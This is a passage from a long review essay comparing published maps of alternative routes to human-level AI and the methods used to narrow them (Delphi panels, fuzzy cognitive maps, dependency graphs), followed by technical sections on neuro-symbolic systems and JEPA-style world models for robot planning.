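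GESDA asked researchers how uncertain future breakthroughs in the field are, how much those breakthroughs would change research and society, and how much people can do about them today. It combines the answers into an "Anticipation Potential" score, which suggests where foresight might be useful rather than which approach is likely to succeed. On GESDA's more recent AI page, for instance, generative AI scores lower because it is already mature and its effects are fairly clear, even though researchers regard it as transformative.

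GESDA's text on alternative AI is more informative than its scores because it makes the future of these approaches depend on whether scaling laws hold, which people can observe. If they hold, the alternatives will probably become "intellectual backwaters". If scaling meets fundamental barriers, the most advanced systems will probably combine many modules that run very different kinds of algorithm. None of the other maps ties the prospects of the alternatives so plainly to a single condition.

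The 5-year and 25-year entries on GESDA's page are probably the wrong way round. Under the 25-year heading, deep learning continues to dominate and draws resources away from its rivals. The 5-year entry describes "an entirely unpredictable era" and warns that predictions at this timescale are inherently unreliable, which makes much more sense for 25 years than for five. The 10-year entry adds that the picture is unclear "even at this timescale", which suggests that a more distant and less certain period comes next. The dominance of deep learning is therefore more likely GESDA's picture of the next five years, and citing the page as a forecast for the middle of the century would be a mistake.

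Alternative AI is no longer a separate topic on GESDA's radar. The current overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, divides the subject into generative AI, world-modelling and embodied AI, AI for science, and AI foundations. It doesn't mention neurosymbolic or Bayesian AI, and it presents causal reasoning as an ability that future AI should have, no longer as a separate school. GESDA still has doubts about scaling. It says that transformers cope badly with continuous signals from the real world, and that progress may need "fundamental conceptual breakthroughs".

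GESDA's new timeline leaves out the conditional wording that made the old page useful, and presents a sequence of events without saying what would have to go right. It predicts that after 10 years, new representations will replace models that depend on correlation, and that after 25, embodied AI will have human-like skill in handling objects and exploring, together with "advanced self-awareness". GESDA's summary is much more cautious, and describes significant advances in world-modelling and embodied AI as nearly 10 years away and highly uncertain.

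### Maps that ask a different question

RAND, an American research organisation that works largely on public policy, had published its own map, "Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence", by April 2025, a few months before the CCC. *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the report. RAND's concern is national strategy. Its researchers doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, so they want the United States to pursue several approaches in its race with China.

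According to AEI, RAND's researchers argue that language models sound confident even when they are wrong, and that they make mistakes when someone rewords a simple problem, which suggests memorisation more than reasoning. The researchers also expect shortages of good text and affordable energy. The alternatives they recommend range from "physics-infused" neural networks, which have physical laws built in, to brain-inspired computing. These would supplement language models, so RAND's portfolio is a hedge in case scaling fails.

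A later interview shows how hard such doubts are to pin down. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), the researcher William Marcellino says that language models have no memory, can't handle symbolic thought and can't really "do" mathematics, however many patterns they learn from it. Yet he also says that a model can win gold in a mathematics competition. His objection must be to how the models reach their answers, or how reliably, rather than whether they can reach them. That concern is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence for a new pathway than an inability to solve the problems would be.

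Google DeepMind's researchers start where most maps end. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suppose that someone has built human-level AI and ask how it might become superintelligence, which they describe informally as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss four routes:

- developers could scale up the human-level system;
- researchers could find a new paradigm;
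- superintelligence could emerge from very large groups of interacting AI systems;
- AI could improve itself recursively, with each generation helping to produce a better one.

A change of paradigm is thus only one of the four routes. Its role also differs from the one in the CCC paper, because human-level AI might arrive before the new paradigm. The routes can easily merge, too. If AI systems do most AI research, they may find the next paradigm, and then it will be hard to say whether the second route or the fourth led to it.

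Genewein and colleagues can describe the far end of the scale fairly precisely because one of them, Marcus Hutter, developed a mathematical theory of an ideal agent. They are much less sure about the stretch in between. They discuss possible bottlenecks on the four routes but leave open how much these would matter. They also say that continued acceleration over the next few years "cannot be ruled out". This is a very weak claim, since someone who put the chance of acceleration at 2% and someone who put it at 90% could both agree with it.

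Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), of Salford Business School in England, spend about 20 pages of *Pathways to AGI* on what AGI is before they turn to routes. They compare AI companies' definitions with those of researchers. They also bring in the theory that people have several distinct intelligences, and the Viable System Model, a management theory about what an organisation needs to survive. The goal changes along the way, since they write about "artificial multiple intelligences" alongside AGI.

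Their chapter on routes, titled "Speculations", covers the origins of today's language models, the insularity of their developers, pathways that nobody followed, and a "system of systems" route. In engineering, that phrase means several independent systems that together do what none of them could do alone. Most maps cover only future routes, so the section on neglected pathways is useful.

### The maps side by side

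| Map | Who made it, and how | Institution or money behind it | Pathways | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Nine authors, after roundtables with AAAI Fellows and other AI researchers | CCC, with an NSF grant | Neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centred, quantum | None; futures need only be possible |
| Fellous and colleagues | Five authors, after a workshop; signed statements from 37 people | Universities and the Salk Institute, where the authors work | NeuroAI, including embodiment and neuromorphic hardware | Embodiment "necessary" as a hypothesis, without odds |
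| GESDA, alternative AI | Text plus researchers' ratings | Foundation and public-private partnership | Neurosymbolic, causal, Bayesian | In words, depending on whether scaling laws hold |
| GESDA, current AI page | Text plus researchers' ratings | The same | World-modelling and embodied AI, new foundations, improved generative AI | World-modelling and embodied AI "highly uncertain" |
| RAND's report, as AEI describes it | RAND's researchers | RAND | Physics-infused networks and brain-inspired computing, within a wider portfolio | Doubt about language models, without odds |
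| Genewein and colleagues | Fourteen authors | Google DeepMind | Scaling, new paradigms, multi-agent collectives, recursive improvement | Acceleration "cannot be ruled out" |
| Fletcher and Vu Khan | Two authors | Salford Business School | System of systems, among others | Routes presented as "speculations" |

The last column contains no numbers. GESDA's two conditional statements come closest to a forecast, but "likely" in them could mean 60% or 95%.

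Two pathways, brain-inspired computing and embodied AI, stand out because they recur on maps with quite different purposes. Both appear in the CCC paper and the NeuroAI report. Brain-inspired computing is also in RAND's portfolio, and embodied AI is also in GESDA's current overview. Multi-agent AI is on both the CCC's list and DeepMind's, although the CCC means teams of specialists that check each other's work, while DeepMind's researchers mean collectives large enough to become superintelligent. Fletcher and Vu Khan's system of systems seems related to both. Neuro-symbolic AI is on the CCC's list and GESDA's older one.

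Quantum AI and human-centred AI appear only on the CCC's list, Bayesian AI only on GESDA's and recursive improvement only on DeepMind's. Not all of these are minority opinions. Human-centred AI has a different goal from most of the others, since its supporters want AI that works well with people more than AI that can do everything alone. Recursive improvement is a way of finding new methods, so it doesn't compete with neuro-symbolic or neuromorphic AI. Quantum AI does look like an outlier, since neither GESDA's two AI pages nor DeepMind's four routes list it separately.

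DeepMind's researchers include scaling as a route, while Jensen and colleagues discuss improvements to deep networks in a separate section, outside their six futures. Interests may play some part in this, since Google can afford enormous training runs and university researchers can't. But the two groups also asked different questions. The CCC wanted to know what comes after the current paradigm, which ruled out scaling as an answer.

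Some techniques count as alternatives on one map and as ordinary deep learning on another. RAND recommends physics-infused networks as an alternative, but Jensen and colleagues class them as an advance within deep learning. They do the same with networks that learn causes, which resemble GESDA's causal AI. The number of maps that favour a "new paradigm" therefore depends on where one draws the line between deep learning and its alternatives.

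The maps are also not independent of each other. The CCC paper refers readers to a 2025 article in *Nature* with 23 authors for an introduction to neuromorphic AI. Three of the 23, Brad Aimone, Chiara Bartolozzi and Gert Cauwenberghs, also contributed statements to the NeuroAI report, and Cauwenberghs is one of its five authors. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but it means that neuromorphic AI's place on both maps is closer to one group's opinion than to two separate endorsements.

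The groups that have mapped the alternatives agree more about what is wrong with current AI than about what to do. The CCC, the NeuroAI researchers, GESDA and RAND all criticize how much energy it uses, and the first three also complain that models don't keep learning. Agreement about a fault gives only limited support to any particular remedy. High energy use is a reason to try neuromorphic chips, but also to compress existing models or combine several small ones, which Jensen and colleagues list among the ways deep learning is already changing.

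## How are many candidate approaches reduced to a few pathways?

Most weaknesses of current AI have several possible remedies, so the list of candidate approaches soon grows longer than a reader could use. Researchers shorten it by screening candidates against criteria, grouping them, pooling experts' judgements or drawing diagrams of what depends on what. All of these methods discard information, and two teams that start with the same candidates can end up with quite different pathways.

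### Screening by criteria

The CCC's task force used four criteria to select futures. A future has to be a fairly unified and bounded paradigm, so that some research projects fit it and others don't. It has to be possible, though not necessarily likely. It has to describe both a new ability and a research approach that might credibly produce it. Finally, it needs a specific technical motive, which can be a shortcoming of current AI or a newly available technique.

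Neuromorphic AI easily meets the criteria for a pathway. Building a chip whose parts behave like neurons clearly counts as neuromorphic AI, whereas compressing a language model to run on an ordinary chip does not, although both save energy. The approach is possible, since companies already sell some of the hardware. It aims to put intelligence in small devices that run on very little power, using circuits that imitate neurons and keep memory and computation close together. The technical motive is that deep networks use a lot of power.

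Continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, would not qualify as a separate pathway because it is a goal with no specified method. Jensen and colleagues list it among the goals that current models fall short of. They remark that people often name abilities they would like AI to have but much less often propose a way to produce them, so the third criterion probably removed many proposals.

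The task force did not apply it very strictly. Human-centred AI has a clear goal, which is to build systems that work well with people because they understand social situations, but its means of getting there are much vaguer. Jensen and colleagues want researchers to build social understanding into the foundations of a system and to draw on social science and studies of animal cognition. The closest they come to describing a technique is "theory of mind" inference, in which a program works out what someone else believes or wants, and they say researchers have built only simple versions.

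Quantum AI meets the fourth criterion because a new technical possibility counts as well as a shortcoming, and the paper gives quantum AI as its example of such a possibility. It would have struggled if a shortcoming had been required. The task force refined its criteria while discussing candidates, so we should expect the two to fit, and passing is only weak evidence of a future's merits.

Screening also ignores how likely a future is, requiring only that it be possible. In 1960 the perceptron would probably have met all four criteria, but so would the hand-coded rules that displaced it, so the criteria would not have helped a funder choose between them.

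### Sorting into groups

Many readers want fewer than six pathways. Grouping similar ones would shorten the list, but the groups depend on which similarities are used. To illustrate this, the table below sorts the CCC's six pathways in two ways, neither of which the CCC proposes.

| Future | Part that changes | Shortcoming it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic | Hardware | High power use |
| Quantum | Hardware | Difficulty with complex reasoning and search |
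| Neuro-symbolic | How the system represents knowledge | Difficulty with complex reasoning and search |
| Multi-agent | What the system interacts with | Difficulty with complex reasoning and search |
| Embodied | What the system interacts with | Weak grasp of the physical and social world |
| Human-centred | What the system interacts with | Weak grasp of the physical and social world |

Sorting the six futures by the part that changes and sorting them by shortcoming both produce three groups, but the groups have little in common. Each scheme puts four of the 15 possible pairs together, and only one pair, embodied and human-centred AI, is together under both. Randomly assigning the futures to groups of the same sizes would give an average of 1.07 shared pairs. The two schemes therefore agree about as much as they would by chance, though six futures are too few for this comparison to mean much.

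Some entries are debatable too. Quantum AI starts from a new kind of machine, so its place in the right-hand column is a guess about where that machine would help most. If it gets its own group, the seven pairs drop to five, and still only one pair shares a group in both schemes.

The choice of grouping matters to anyone who divides money by pathway. If a funder supports one approach from each group, neuromorphic AI has to compete with quantum AI under the first scheme. Under the second, it gets funded automatically because it is the only approach in its group.

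Both schemes are valid. Sorting by part is useful to someone planning laboratories, because new hardware requires different equipment and skills from new software. Sorting by shortcoming suits someone who wants a particular fault fixed by any method. Six futures can be sorted into three groups in 90 ways, so anyone mapping them should explain the purpose of the grouping they choose.

Grouping approaches hides the differences within each group. "New hardware" would cover both neuromorphic chips that a customer can buy and quantum machines that, according to Jensen and colleagues, cannot yet directly handle problems with thousands of variables. A reader who saw only the heading might think the two were equally far along.

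General morphological analysis is a more systematic way of building groups. Analysts divide a problem into dimensions, list the possible conditions of each, and form scenarios by taking one condition from every dimension. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to the future of AI. They used 14 dimensions, among them the AI paradigm, the speed at which AI improves and the state of international governance. These gave 15,116,544 combinations. (They report 47 conditions, but the numbers they multiply add up to 46. One more condition would have added roughly four or five million combinations, which shows how fast such lists grow.)

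Fifteen million scenarios are too many to read, but there are only about a thousand pairs of conditions from different dimensions. In the next step, the cross-consistency assessment, analysts look for pairs whose conditions contradict each other. Ruling out one pair removes every scenario that contains it, between about 0.9 and 1.7 million in this case. The analysts then cluster the remaining scenarios.

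Ruling out combinations of features is efficient, but a single mistake can remove many futures that should have been kept. In 2009, deep learning researchers often assumed that perception and movement should come before language. An analyst who therefore ruled out fluent language without physical skills would have removed every future that included today's language models.

Kilian and colleagues also had experts rate the likelihood and impact of each condition separately, and they scored each pair of conditions by averaging its ratings. An average can't show whether two conditions tend to occur together. For example, heads and tails each have a 50% chance on a coin toss, but they never both come up. The consistency check rules out contradictory pairs like this one but leaves in pairs that are only unlikely. The study also didn't produce a map of pathways, because it was about risk and the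 technical route was one of its 14 dimensions.

### Pooling experts' judgements

A few people make the decisions in screening and grouping, but the Delphi technique spreads them over a panel of experts. The experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, usually with reasons. The organisers then circulate a summary of the answers, and the experts can revise their own. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity should make it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one.

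The Delphi technique works with large panels. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 AI risks and estimated the chance of several levels of harm from each over the next five years. Gruetzemacher and Paradice, who in 2019 recommended Delphi for mapping human-level AI, mention a commercial version that can handle up to 500 experts.

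A Delphi study of pathways could ask the panel how much each candidate would contribute to human-level AI, and drop those with low ratings. The results would look precise, but readers would need to interpret them carefully. For example, the panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm, if developers and governments took no new precautions, at 21.5% on average (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval describes uncertainty about the average, so individual experts' estimates could fall far outside it. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against real frequencies.

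A panel can also move towards agreement without becoming more accurate. Suppose three experts put the chance that a pathway will succeed at 10%, 30% and 80%. After seeing one another's estimates, each moves halfway towards the average of 40%, so they now say 25%, 35% and 60%. Their estimates are closer together, but the average is still 40%, so it is no more accurate than before. Revision can improve the average, for instance when a well-informed expert gives the others a reason they hadn't thought of, but it makes the average worse when a correct minority gives in to the majority.

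Saeri and colleagues argue that the rounds clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions and help distinguish stable consensus from premature convergence. This is plausible, but a panel's stable consensus can still be wrong. Answers to their own questions can't be checked until the five-year period ends in late 2030, and answers to questions about routes to human-level AI may take longer to check.

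Some experiments replace the experts with language models. Agreement among the models deserves even less weight, since models trained on much the same text may agree because they share the same mistakes. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes one such experiment, which ran for a set number of rounds instead of stopping at consensus.

*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists several weaknesses of consensus methods, including Delphi. One is the loss of "conditional nuance". An expert may think that neuromorphic chips will matter a great deal if electricity becomes scarce and very little otherwise, but can enter only one number on the form. Studies also define consensus in different ways, and some have lost more than 90% of their participants between rounds. Dropouts can create agreement even when nobody changes their mind. If the expert who said 80% had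 left, the remaining estimates would have been closer together and the panel's average would have fallen to 20%.

Several groups have used Delphi to study advanced AI since 2019, but there still seems to be no Delphi study of the technical routes themselves. Gruetzemacher's doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), used the method to find questions worth forecasting and produced a research agenda. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2026) drew on 335 people from 65 countries and listed 41 possible requirements for governing AGI worldwide.

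### Drawing what depends on what

Ratings describe each candidate separately, but progress on one may depend on progress on another. A household robot, for example, may need both better hands and better planning. Dependency graphs show these links as arrows between milestones.

Technology roadmapping is the most familiar way to put milestones in order. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe three phases, in which a group prepares, draws up the roadmap and follows up on it. They count eight purposes a roadmap can serve, from product planning to long-range planning, and eight formats it can take, including bar charts, flow charts and plain text. The method suits a company that knows what it wants to build and can work backwards from there. A roadmap usually keeps the sequence the group agreed on and discards the others.

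The failure of the 2009 workshop is weak evidence that roadmapping doesn't work for human-level AI, though Gruetzemacher and Paradice draw that conclusion and call the failure the best evidence for the alternatives they propose. Graphs and flow charts are among the eight formats, so the method allowed participants to draw several routes side by side. They disagreed because each favoured a route that suited their own research, and people would bring the same preferences to any other kind of workshop. Roadmapping also continued with Gil and Selman's 20-year roadmap, which came out in 2019 and had dated milestones, although human-level AI was not its goal.

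Scenario network mapping is one proposed alternative. About 20 people meet for a workshop of several days and produce 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional scenario planning. Each scenario is a possible future development, and arrows link it to the developments it helps cause. Participants focus more on clusters of related scenarios than on single ones. Gruetzemacher and Paradice particularly like the "holonic principle", which treats every scenario as a whole, a part of something larger and a system of smaller parts. A robot hand, for instance, is a device in its own right, a part of a household robot, and an assembly of motors and sensors. A map drawn this way can show several levels at once, so it relies less on a single choice of groups.

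The number of possible arrows is the main practical difficulty. Fifty scenarios allow 2,450 arrows, counting both directions, and discussing each for one minute would take about 41 hours, so participants will skip most of them. A missing arrow can therefore mean that the group saw no link or that it never considered one, and a reader of the map can't tell which. The method also leaves out how strong each link is and how long its effect would take. Gruetzemacher and Paradice acknowledge that planners normally use such maps for factors such as markets and economic forces, and seldom for the technical parts of a new technology.

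Fuzzy cognitive maps add numbers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used plain cognitive maps in the 1970s to draw people's beliefs about causes as networks of arrows, and the fuzzy version followed in the 1980s. Each node has a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and each arrow has a weight for the strength of the influence. A computer then updates all the nodes again and again with a rule like this:

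x_i(t + 1) = f( Σ_j w_ji · x_j(t) )

Here x_i is the value of node i, t counts the rounds, and w_ji is the weight of the arrow from node j to node i. The computer multiplies the value of each input by the weight of its arrow and adds up the results. The function f keeps the total within bounds. In the simplest case, it turns any total above 1 into 1 and any total below 0 into 0.

An invented map has three nodes. A stands for realistic simulators, B for robots that can apply what they learned in simulation to the real world, and C for robots that are skilful in any home. The weights are 0.8 from A to B, 0.2 from A to C and 0.5 from B to C. To see what would follow if excellent simulators existed, the analyst holds A at 1 and starts B and C at 0.

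In the first round, B rises to 0.8 and C to 0.2. In the second round, B adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to C, raising it to 0.6, and no values change after that.

Suppose another expert thinks that skills from simulation would help much less in real homes and sets the weight from B to C at 0.1. C then settles at 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, less than half its earlier value. The change in that one weight accounts for the whole difference. If the organisers average the two experts' weights, C settles at 0.44, a result that neither expert believes. Averaging also hides the most useful result of the exercise, which is that the two experts should discuss how well skills carry over from simulation.

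The choice of f also affects the result, although it is a technical setting unrelated to robots. Many analysts use a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), instead of hard limits. With that curve, C settles at about 0.63 for the first expert and 0.57 for the second, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.32 to less than 0.07.

Fuzzy cognitive maps can also include loops, which are useful because a technology often helps improve the things it came from. For example, skilful household robots might collect data that improve what other robots learn in simulation. With the first expert's weights, adding an arrow of weight 0.5 from C back to B raises B to its limit of 1, and C then settles at 0.7. Without the limit, B would have reached 1.2, which is outside the scale of 0 to 1.

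The final values are hard to interpret. A value of 0.6 for C shows how strongly the assumptions favour C, and is mainly useful for comparing one set of assumptions with another. It is not a 60% chance of skilful robots or a date for their arrival. Turning a graph into probabilities takes further assumptions. The method also discards the experts' reasons for their weights, unless the organisers record them separately.

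*A holistic framework for forecasting transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) proposed a related technique, judgmental distillation mapping, which is meant to combine many forecasts in one map of technologies. The 2020 dissertation developed and demonstrated two new scenario-mapping techniques. They belong to the same family as scenario network maps and fuzzy cognitive maps, but their subject was transformative AI, meaning AI that could greatly change society, whether or not it is human-level. The CCC's 2025 paper describes its six futures one at a time and has no diagram of how they depend on each other.

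### Finding the milestones to watch

A dependency graph can also shorten the list by showing which milestones deserve the most attention. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose using these graphs to find "canaries", or early warnings of major advances in AI.

Their method starts with a particular event, such as the arrival of human-level AI. Organisers ask experts for milestones leading to it. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow means at least that progress on the first milestone allows progress on the second. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block the way to something important.

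For the first step, Cremer and Whittlestone sensibly suggest asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, rather than for milestones to human-level AI, which are outside their expertise. They would also ask psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limit then becomes a milestone. They also want specialists in child development and animal minds on the panel, because those specialists know the order in which abilities appear in nature. That order should be used with caution, because AI did not gain the abilities on the 2009 group's grid in the order that a child does.

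To try the method, they used earlier interviews with 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience. The interviews had produced 34 limitations of deep learning, from grammar to causal reasoning and conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and picked out three candidates:

- representations that allow "variable binding", which means attaching a symbol to something the system has learned so that it can reuse it elsewhere;
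- flexible memory, which stores knowledge in a form that the system can retrieve and update in new situations;
- positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

In the graph, for example, flexible memory has one incoming arrow, from compact representations, because a system can't store everything in full detail. It has five outgoing arrows. One leads to continual learning, because a system that learns over time has to find and change what it stored before. Another leads to acting in complicated settings where rewards come late, because the system must remember which of its actions led to the rewards.

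Events since 2021 allow a rough check. Variable binding was supposed to underpin abilities including grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models now write grammatical text and do well in mathematics competitions. Researchers can argue either that the models acquired something like variable binding during training or that they managed without it. This is a problem because a canary is useful only if people can tell when the milestone has been reached. The branch that starts from flexible memory has held up better. In 2025 Jensen and colleagues still listed continual learning and long-term memory among the things that large models had not mastered. This fits the arrow between the two, though it doesn't prove that one depends on the other.

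A weakness of counting arrows is that the result can depend on how limitations are grouped into milestones. The first candidate's name covers three entries on the list of limitations: representation, variable binding and disentanglement (separating an observation into its components). A milestone that combines three entries can easily have more arrows than one that stands for a single entry. Splitting it might remove it from the list of canaries, even if nobody's beliefs about AI changed. Cremer and Whittlestone expect researchers to divide milestones as they understand them better and to add unforeseen arrows, so the canaries could change too.

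The count also treats a weak influence the same as an essential requirement, and the graph does not show how long after a warning the next advance would come. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that it could come too quickly for anyone to prepare. Because missing a warning could be harmful, they suggest a low threshold for what counts as a canary, even if some turn out to be false. This makes missed warnings less likely, but it also makes the method less useful for shortening a list. They also worry that a good map of milestones would show developers what to work on and speed up the advances it was meant to warn about.

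The method has not yet had a full trial. An earlier version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), presented results from an "initial implementation", but in their 2021 paper Cremer and Whittlestone call their graph far from definitive, because the method's value lies in having a group of experts debate the arrows. Others have since gathered material for the first step. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers which milestones would considerably change their minds about AI taking over AI research. Coding ability came up eight times, and one participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. A dependency graph would also need the researchers' views on how the milestones are linked, such as whether better coding would be enough to produce that tenfold gain or whether something else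 would have to come first.

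## Which pathways would change how a system represents the world and learns?

Flexible memory and similar milestones are abilities that more than one method might supply. Four pathways would change the software. Neuro-symbolic AI joins a neural network to explicit logic. World models predict the results of actions so that a machine can plan, and embodied AI gives that machine a body. Experience-driven learning relies more on trial and error than on human examples. New sequence architectures would replace the transformer inside language models. All four pathways keep neural networks but use them for different functions.

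### Joining a network to logic

A neural network can break a rule even after training on thousands of examples of it, and nobody can simply find the rule in the weights and correct it. Jensen and colleagues hope explicit logic would ease both problems and help AI handle cases unlike its training data.

*DeepProbLog* (2018) describes a programming language in which a logic program can call a neural network. In the simplest demonstration, the system adds two handwritten digits shown in separate pictures. For each picture, the network assigns a probability to every digit from 0 to 9. The programmer writes the rule for addition, which takes one line in the extended version, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019).

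Suppose the network gives the first picture an 80% chance of being a 1 and a 20% chance of being a 2. It gives the second picture a 10% chance of being a 1 and a 90% chance of being a 2. The logic program finds two combinations that make 3, multiplies the probabilities within each and adds the results:

P(sum = 3) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

The sum is 2 with probability 0.08 and 4 with probability 0.18.

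The developers can train the network without labelling any digits, using only the correct sum for each pair of pictures. If that sum is 3, training adjusts the network to raise the 0.74 probability. A small increase in the probability that the first digit is 1 raises the total by 0.9 times that amount, but the same increase for 2 raises it by only 0.1 times that amount. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first picture as a 1.

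For longer numbers, the programmer writes a rule that multiplies by ten for each place, and the network still only has to recognise single digits. A network that learned addition purely from examples would not be guaranteed to handle longer sums.

One drawback is that someone has to write the rules, and few subjects have rules as clear as those of addition. In another experiment with the language, the programmer left gaps in the procedure for adding, and two networks had to learn which digit to write down and which to carry. The programmer had less to write but still had to supply the rest of the procedure. Exact calculation can also take a lot of computation. Two three-digit numbers have a million possible readings, and although addition offers shortcuts, many other problems don't. Jensen and colleagues say that researchers have found no universal way to connect a network's continuous numbers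 to the separate symbols of logic.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects more fundamentally to building in human knowledge. He argued in a 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research that the biggest advances came from machines with little built-in knowledge and a lot of computing power, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

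In the other main neuro-symbolic design, a network proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks it, which requires fewer handwritten rules about the subject. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way in mathematics, with a formal proof system as the checker. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs that people had written and generated a hundred million more by working with the checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

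A neural network that usually fails to prove a theorem can still be useful if a reliable checker tests its attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being a valid proof, and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts will include at least one valid proof about 99% of the time. The checker can identify it without anyone reading the failed attempts. But the checker only confirms that the formal statement has been proved, so a person still has to check that the statement matches the original question. Most medical or legal advice has no such checker.

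Results from the 2025 Olympiad suggest that the formal checker does more to make proofs certain than to help a system find them. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes proofs for a formal checker, proved five of the six problems. A version of Google's Gemini also solved five, but it wrote ordinary mathematical prose and used no formal checker. Human graders had to read Gemini's proofs, whereas a computer could verify Seed-Prover's. In both kinds of neuro-symbolic system, deep learning handles perception or generates guesses, and the symbolic part keeps the result within the rules.

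### Predicting a summary of the world

World models are meant to correct a different weakness. Language models learn about the physical world mostly from what people have written about it. A model could instead learn from video by predicting the next frame pixel by pixel, but much of the computation would go into details that nobody can predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. The path of a moving object is easier to predict and more useful.

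Yann LeCun's joint-embedding approach avoids the grass by changing what the model predicts. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. A predictor then takes the current representation and an action, and predicts the representation of the next picture. In the simplest version the loss is

‖ pred(enc(x_t), a_t) − enc(x_{t+1}) ‖²

where x_t is the picture at time t and a_t is the action. The encoder is free to leave out the grass, because nothing in this loss requires it to rebuild the picture.

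That freedom also allows a useless solution. If the encoder turns every picture into the same list of numbers, the predictor only has to repeat that list, and the loss falls to zero. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because its target is the next picture, which training can't change.

Assran and colleagues prevent collapse by taking the targets from a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. The error adjusts only the first encoder. Other teams use a pretrained encoder and freeze its weights. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty to the loss, which measures how far the representations' values along each of 1,024 random directions depart from a bell curve. If every picture had the same representation, the values would form a spike instead of a bell, and the penalty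 would be high. With this method, a model of only 15 million parameters can learn from raw pixels on one graphics processor in a few hours.

The small model learned some physics. Maes and colleagues showed it scenes in which an object suddenly jumped to another place or changed colour. Its prediction error rose sharply after the jumps in all three environments, but the rise after colour changes was smaller and not statistically significant. The model did worse than competing models in the simplest environment, a pair of rooms, possibly because representations of such a simple world don't naturally follow a bell curve in many dimensions.

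Preventing collapse does not guarantee a good representation. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports that with several standard remedies, including the bell-curve penalty, the representation still mixed up tipped cups with upright ones. A robot that judges its progress by distance in such a representation could knock a cup over and count that as success. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a similar fault, where the encoder avoids collapse but omits physical information that planning needs. Also training the encoder on physical quantities helped, especially when data were scarce. But someone has to supply those quantities, which weakens one advantage of the approach, that it could learn from unlabelled video.

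### Planning with the model

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes how LeCun's 2022 design would use a world model. The model predicts the outcomes of several possible plans, a cost module scores each outcome, and a planner carries out only the first step of the plan with the lowest cost. The system then observes the result and plans again.

In current robot experiments the goal is usually a picture, such as one of a cup in its intended place. The model predicts a representation of how each plan would end, and the planner looks for the plan whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's. It tries many random sequences of actions, keeps the best, draws new sequences close to them and repeats. The robot needs no reward and no training on the particular task. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites research that found that taking actions into account and predicting representations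 instead of pixels are key to this kind of planning.

V-JEPA 2 is the best-known system of this kind. Assran and colleagues trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. With the resulting model, robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data could pick up objects and move them.

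For the longer tasks, however, people had to give the robot intermediate goals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the same planner failed every time at moving a cup or a box when it received only a picture of the final state. The planner favors actions that immediately make the scene look more like the goal, but a robot arm has to start by moving away from the goal to fetch the cup. Errors also build up over longer plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

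The remedy was a second world model that predicts further ahead in larger steps. Its predictions serve as intermediate goals for the detailed model. Success rose from 0% to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box, across 50 trials each. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and Rabbat, 2026) also gave each level its own representation. On a simulated maze task, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation used for planning.

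In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) instead scaled up a single-level model, training predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error followed a scaling law, L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C), where C is computation and E is the error floor. The exponent changes as C grows, unlike in the simpler law for language models. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the two larger models.

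Abilities in simulation appeared in a sensible order as computation increased. The models could guide a robot's arm to a position after about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, and get round an obstacle after 10^21 to 10^22. None could push an object towards a target until about 10^22. On a real arm, the results were more mixed:

| Model | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
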